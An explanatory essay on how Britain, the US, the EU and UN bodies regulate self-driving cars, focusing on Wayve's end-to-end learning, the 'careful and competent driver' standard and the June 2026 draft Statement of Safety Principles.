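Regulators can write rules for self-driving cars in two ways. An outcome-based rule, such as "drive at least as safely as a careful and competent driver", sets the result a company must achieve and lets the company choose the method. A prescriptive rule, such as "carry this sensor and this map", specifies the components, methods or tests the company must use.

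An inspector can quickly check whether a car has the sensor and the map. But a car with both may still drive badly, and a company with a better method has to wait for someone to rewrite the rule. The careful-driver rule allows any design, but someone has to establish whether the car meets that standard.

Kendall does not seem to have chosen between the two in any public interview or speech, and he did not use the phrase "outcome-based" when he gave evidence to the House of Commons Transport Committee in October 2022. He did tell the committee that Wayve was "really happy" with the Law Commissions' proposals, which leaned towards outcomes, and that the Commissions had taken up many of Wayve's recommendations. According to the Scottish Law Commission, people who answered the Commissions' consultation wanted clear guidance, but "focusing on outcomes in a technology-neutral way".

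Kendall was most excited by the Commissions' distinction between journeys with a user in charge and those without one, because it would help the public know which systems to trust. His view concerns responsibility and would be compatible with either kind of technical rule.

Wayve has been more specific. Writing for the company in *Unlocking the safe deployment of embodied artificial intelligence through intelligent regulation*, Gates (2023) argued that general methods of checking AI were not enough for cars. She wanted safety cases, sector-specific rules, and a regulator that knows vehicles, such as the VCA. A safety case suits an outcome-based system because the company chooses how to argue that its car is safe, and the regulator decides whether the argument is sound.

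### Why the choice matters to Wayve

Most older self-driving systems split the job into parts, such as recognising objects, planning a path and controlling the car, and engineers wrote much of the code that joined them. Wayve uses end-to-end learning, in which a single neural network does the whole job. An inspector could look in an older system for the instruction that makes the car stop at a red light. Wayve's network contains no such instruction, and the car stops because training adjusted a very large number of numerical values in the network until it did.

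A regulation that required companies to submit written driving rules, or to keep planning in a separate module, could therefore exclude Wayve no matter how well its cars drove.

In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*, Kendall recalled hundreds of meetings where people told him end-to-end learning was unsafe or impossible to interpret. He accepted that the complaint about interpretability was reasonable five or ten years earlier, but said engineers now had good tools for studying how these networks reason. He also thought it "naive" to expect to trace an outcome from a complex intelligent machine to a single line of code.

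He was also sceptical of people who want end-to-end AI "with hard constraints", and said that hybrids of learned and rule-based software often get "the worst of both worlds". He did not say what the law should require. But if a regulator insisted on a hand-written safety layer, Wayve would have to add a component that its chief executive thinks makes the product more expensive and possibly worse.

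A rule requiring detailed maps would also hurt Wayve, because its cars follow ordinary sat-nav directions and do not need the specially surveyed maps that some competitors use. Kendall said in the podcast that Wayve had driven in over 500 cities that year, and had shown a Nissan to the media in Tokyo four months after first driving there. If every city needed an approved map first, Wayve would lose much of its advantage in expanding to new cities quickly.

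A rule requiring a particular sensor would probably matter less. Wayve trains its software on cars that have only cameras and on cars that also have radar and lidar, which measures distance with lasers. Kendall favours using all three on driverless cars and says the set costs under $2,000.

Some of Wayve's competitors doubt that end-to-end learning is enough. Christian Senger, who runs Volkswagen's self-driving business, predicted in Autocar's *A ride in UK's first autonomous taxi reveals the future* that "regulators in Europe will not accept end-to-end AI", because nobody can prove how it works. Volkswagen's own robotaxis combine AI with rule-based software. IoT Insider reported in September 2026 that Waymo also uses end-to-end models, alongside conventional software and maps, and has argued that such models alone cannot guarantee safety at scale.

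Both companies have a commercial reason to say this, as Wayve does to want rules that apply regardless of design. Waymo's opinion carries more weight because its cars have driven tens of millions of miles without anyone at the wheel. That record shows that Waymo's mixture works, but it doesn't rule out that a purely learned system could work too.

The pedestrian charity Living Streets, which sells neither system, argues in *Autonomous Vehicles* that operating safely around pedestrians matters more than the underlying technology, and that there is limited evidence on how well the different approaches do this. That supports outcome-based rules, but also asking Wayve for a lot of evidence.

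### Is "careful and competent" good enough?

In 2022 the government proposed that self-driving vehicles should be as safe as a competent and careful human driver, and called this its "safety ambition". Kendall promised MPs that Wayve would meet it. In 2023 the House of Commons Transport Committee called the ambition "too weak and too vague" and asked for "a clearer, more stretching threshold".

The charge of weakness came partly from research on public attitudes. Ed Houghton of DG Cities, a consultancy, had asked people how much safer a self-driving car would need to be before they used it, and some said twice or ten times as safe. Jack Stilgoe of University College London told the House of Commons Transport Committee that nobody yet knew how much risk the public would accept. He said passengers expect far more safety from trains and planes than from cars, and may expect the same of a vehicle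 they cannot control. He also pointed out that average safety could improve while some people faced new risks. If a car killed someone, its maker would struggle to defend the death by citing an average.

The government replies that a careful and competent driver is already better than the average one, so the standard should reduce casualties, and that a higher bar would delay the benefit. This is a good argument if the cars really are that safe, because ordinary drivers would go on killing about five people a day while the public waited for perfection. But it doesn't fully answer Stilgoe, since people might reject a technology that saves lives overall if they distrust it or think someone else gets the benefit.

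Kendall is aiming higher than the legal minimum. He said in the podcast that cameras alone could reach human level, "but we want to go beyond human level". The standard allows Wayve to do so but doesn't require it.

The complaint about vagueness is harder to answer. David Wong of the Society of Motor Manufacturers and Traders supported the phrase but told the committee that it lacked a clear legal meaning. Siddartha Khastgir of the University of Warwick said engineers would struggle to turn it into something they could build. When asked for a definition, Claire Wren of the Department for Transport said such a driver would not speed, jump a red light or crowd a cyclist when overtaking. These examples are useful, but many bad drivers also avoid all three on a given day.

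Counting crashes would be more precise, but it takes hundreds of millions of miles of driving. David Metz, a former chief scientist at the Department for Transport, told the committee that Britain has one road death for every 140 million miles driven. A self-driving fleet with the same death rate would have a chance of roughly e^(−*m*/140) of driving *m* million miles without killing anyone, which falls below 5% at about 420 million miles. So a fleet would need to drive that far without a death before we could be reasonably confident that it was safer than average. If the 15 cars licensed for Wayve and Uber's London trial each drove 50,000 miles a year, they would need about 560 years. Even that would only show that they were safer than the average driver, not that they were safer than a careful and competent one.

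Less serious crashes happen more often, so data on them can show sooner whether driverless cars are safer than human drivers. Waymo's research, which the UK government's *Automated vehicles* (2026) cites, found 85% fewer serious-injury crashes than with human drivers over 56.7 million driverless miles. The government accepts that this evidence covers one company in the US, and that other companies' cars may perform differently.

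### Explanation and trust

At the October 2022 hearing, Ruth Cadbury said that when she was cycling she looked at drivers to judge what they would do, and could not do that with a driverless car. Kendall replied that the previous week, near Highbury Corner in north London, a bus driver had put an arm out and waved, and Wayve's car had slowed to let the bus out. His example showed that the car could respond to a person's signal, but didn't answer Cadbury's question about how a cyclist would judge what the car would do.

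Paul Newman of Oxbotica thought the more important question was whether people could trust the reasons behind the car's driving, and told the MPs that "explainability has to be a foundation of being able to be trustworthy." After an incident, he said, a company should be able to explain why the car drove as it did and prove that it had fixed any fault. He wanted an independent body to see the data all the time, including data on near misses, so it could challenge a company before anyone got hurt.

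Stilgoe made a similar argument, using aviation as an example. He said flying became much safer because investigators put learning ahead of blame and because governments did not let airlines keep accident data to themselves. The Transport Committee agreed that access to data should come before commercial confidentiality.

Wayve's design is most open to criticism on this point. Kendall's response is Lingo-1, a system Wayve launched in September 2023 that answers questions in plain English about what the car is doing and why. He told Fortune (2023) that language was "such a powerful way" to make driving AI safe and understandable. In the later podcast, he suggested that regulators might one day ask the system directly why it had acted as it did.

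Reading the system's explanation would certainly be easier than reading the network's internal values, but a sentence can be plausible without describing what actually caused the car to move. If the explanation for braking is a cyclist, a regulator could rerun the scene in simulation without the cyclist and see whether the car still brakes. Without checks like that, a fluent explanation could make people trust the car more than they should.

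A regulator could also judge a car only by how it drives, without explanations. That may be enough to approve a car that performs well, but it helps less after a crash, when the regulator needs to know whether the same fault could happen again.

### The draft Statement of Safety Principles

Ministers had to settle some of these arguments in the Statement of Safety Principles. In the draft of 17 June 2026, the government set the standard as equivalent to careful and competent human drivers, although the Act would have let it aim higher. It then described how such a vehicle should behave. The vehicle should:

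1. follow traffic law and the Highway Code;
2. stay under control at all times;
3. predict, detect and respond to hazards;
4. adapt to the road and the weather;
5. behave predictably and signal its intentions clearly;
6. improve road safety for all, without a disproportionate increase in risk for any group;
7. interact safely with other road users, particularly those most at risk in a collision;
8. respond safely to the emergency services;
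9. drive itself only within the limits of its design;
10. suit the place where it will operate.

None of the ten principles specifies a sensor, a map or a type of software, so the draft allows end-to-end learning. Kendall does not appear to have commented publicly on the draft.

The government rejected the Transport Committee's call for a higher standard. It argued that nobody had defined one, and that a higher standard would go beyond the planned international rules and slow authorisation. When the previous government consulted on the same standard in 2022, 56% of respondents supported it and 39% opposed it. DG Cities later found that a higher standard could significantly increase public support. The government reported this finding but did not raise the standard.

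It also rejected a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. It argued that Britain's early fleets will be too small to produce statistically meaningful results, and that some police forces have had problems recording collisions. Crash figures also arrive too late to help a minister decide whether to authorise a new vehicle. These are good reasons not to make a crash rate the entry test, but weaker reasons to have no numerical goal at all, because the Act already requires ministers to monitor the whole fleet and report every year.

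Instead, assessors will look for the listed behaviours. The DVSA and the VCA have adapted the framework that examiners use to test human drivers, and will try it first on the pilot schemes. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a similar approach for automated lane keeping. It would define a careful and competent driver as one good enough to start training as a driving examiner.

The government reasons that if each vehicle behaves like a careful and competent driver, the whole fleet will be as safe as such drivers. That does not necessarily follow, because software might drive well for an hour and then fail at something no examiner would think to include in a test. A human who passes a driving test can usually recognise a fallen tree or a child in a costume without having met either in the test. Simulation and track tests can cover more situations, but only the ones that people think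 of or software generates.

The draft does respond to some of Stilgoe's concerns. The sixth principle is meant to stop an improvement in average safety from hiding greater danger to a particular group, such as cyclists. Under the tenth, a company that compares its cars with human drivers should use data from comparable places and from sober, attentive, law-abiding drivers in Great Britain, so Waymo could not rely on American crash figures alone.

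Explainability is not among the principles. The government thinks other parts of the system should deal with it, along with cybersecurity and learning from incidents. The omission helps Wayve at the authorisation stage, but whether cars' decisions must be explainable, as Newman demands, will depend on rules that ministers have yet to finish.

The consultation closed on 9 September, according to the UK government's *Public invited to have their say on self-driving vehicle safety* (2026), and the Statement was still a draft in late November.

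### The United States

American carmakers do not need government approval before they sell a new model. They certify for themselves that it meets the federal safety standards. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, can then test cars, investigate defects and order recalls.

Those standards often set detailed requirements for equipment such as brakes, lights and mirrors, but they include no test of how well software drives. A company may therefore need no special federal permission to add self-driving software to a car with a normal steering wheel and pedals. This should suit Wayve, which puts its software into carmakers' existing models. A car without those controls may need an exemption, which covers up to 2,500 vehicles a year for each manufacturer.

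Under President Trump, the federal government has moved to reduce barriers to self-driving cars. In April 2025 the Department of Transportation announced a framework to speed up their deployment. It made exemptions available to more vehicles and simplified crash reporting, but kept the requirement to report serious crashes. Congress had not passed a general law on self-driving cars by the end of 2025.

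US states decide whether and how self-driving cars may use their roads. California requires permits from its Department of Motor Vehicles to test and deploy them, and from another agency to carry passengers. Arizona requires much less, mainly a statement that the vehicle can obey traffic law and stop safely on its own if something goes wrong.

A company can start sooner under this system, but regulators often learn about problems after the cars are already on public roads. In October 2023 a driverless car run by Cruise, a General Motors company, dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco after another car had knocked her into its path. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later, partly because it found that the company had misrepresented safety information. Britain's AV Act requires more checks before launch, though it also gives ministers powers to act afterwards.

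Kendall seems to have made no public statement about self-certification or American permits. In his best-known comments on the US, he told MPs in 2022 that anyone in Phoenix, Arizona, could use an app to call a car with nobody in the front seat, and that he had tried it and found it "remarkable". He was correcting the previous witnesses, who had given the impression that no such commercial service existed.

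The company's treatment of local people impressed him. "The community told me that they really felt part of developing the technology," he said. He concluded that companies should introduce the cars gradually and avoid "dumping this technology on the public". He said Wayve briefed local councils and answered their questions before it began testing in a new place.

This was one visitor's impression, and Phoenix is an unusually easy place to introduce driverless cars. Ian Wainwright of the Chartered Institute of Logistics and Transport told the same inquiry that the city had plenty of pavements but nobody on them, because it was too hot. Relations there may be good partly because there are few pedestrians for the cars to disturb.

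Kendall has been less complimentary about the engineering, saying in the podcast that going to Phoenix with "a ton of infrastructure and expensive hardware" would have "limited runway". Waymo, which ran the Phoenix service, has nevertheless expanded to San Francisco and other cities.

### The European Union and the new UN rules

The EU requires type approval before sale. An authority in one member state checks a model against common rules, and the other states accept the result. In September 2022 the EU extended type approval to the driving systems of fully automated vehicles, but only for small production runs, as the lawyer Brian Wong explained in *EU Type Approval for Automated Driving Systems*. The limit for passenger cars was then 1,500 of each type a year. That is enough for a robotaxi service in a few cities but far too few for a carmaker that wants the software in a mass-market model.

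Type approval also doesn't let a car drive itself everywhere in the EU, because member states control their own traffic law. A 2021 German law, for example, lets driverless vehicles run in defined areas once the local authorities have approved them. The law firm Browne Jacobson calls the EU approach "fragmented", with a general safety regulation, separate technical rules beneath it and international standards alongside.

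Some people in the industry find this frustrating. One executive told Fortune (2025) that American companies could deal directly with government agencies, but Europe had "more bureaucracy, more caution". Omer Keilaf, whose company Innoviz makes lidar, said San Francisco was as hard to drive in as European cities, so "Europe's streets aren't an excuse".

Kendall does not seem to have said anything similar about EU rules. When Ben Bradshaw asked in 2022 what Britain could learn from other countries, Newman praised the UN committees that write vehicle standards, and Kendall did not add to that answer. Gates, writing for Wayve in 2023, said France and Germany were already creating frameworks for deployment, but her point was that Britain might fall behind them.

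The UN committees have since drafted a regulation for automated driving systems. It would require a company to have a safety management system, write a structured safety case and report on how its cars perform in use. Inspectors would assess the company's test methods. The general standard is that of a competent and careful human driver, much as in Britain. In June 2026 the UK government expected the regulation to take effect in early 2027, if countries adopted it. The US does not belong to the UN agreement under which countries recognise each other's vehicle approvals, so American self-certification would continue.

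As the UK government describes it, the UN regulation requires an outcome and also prescribes duties about evidence and management. It does not appear to dictate how the software works. If that is right, Senger's prediction about European regulators may be too pessimistic, but Wayve would still have to persuade them with its safety case.

Common rules would help Wayve because it wants to sell the same basic software to carmakers around the world. In the Department for Business and Trade's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2026), the company committed to supporting "harmonised global rules and regulations". Kendall came closest to saying this in the podcast, where he said that building the software into carmakers' own vehicles would let them be "homologated all around the world", meaning officially approved for sale. He was making a business argument, but it depends on countries accepting similar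 evidence. Common rules also make it harder for any one country to ask for more. The British government cited the UN draft as a reason not to set a higher standard.
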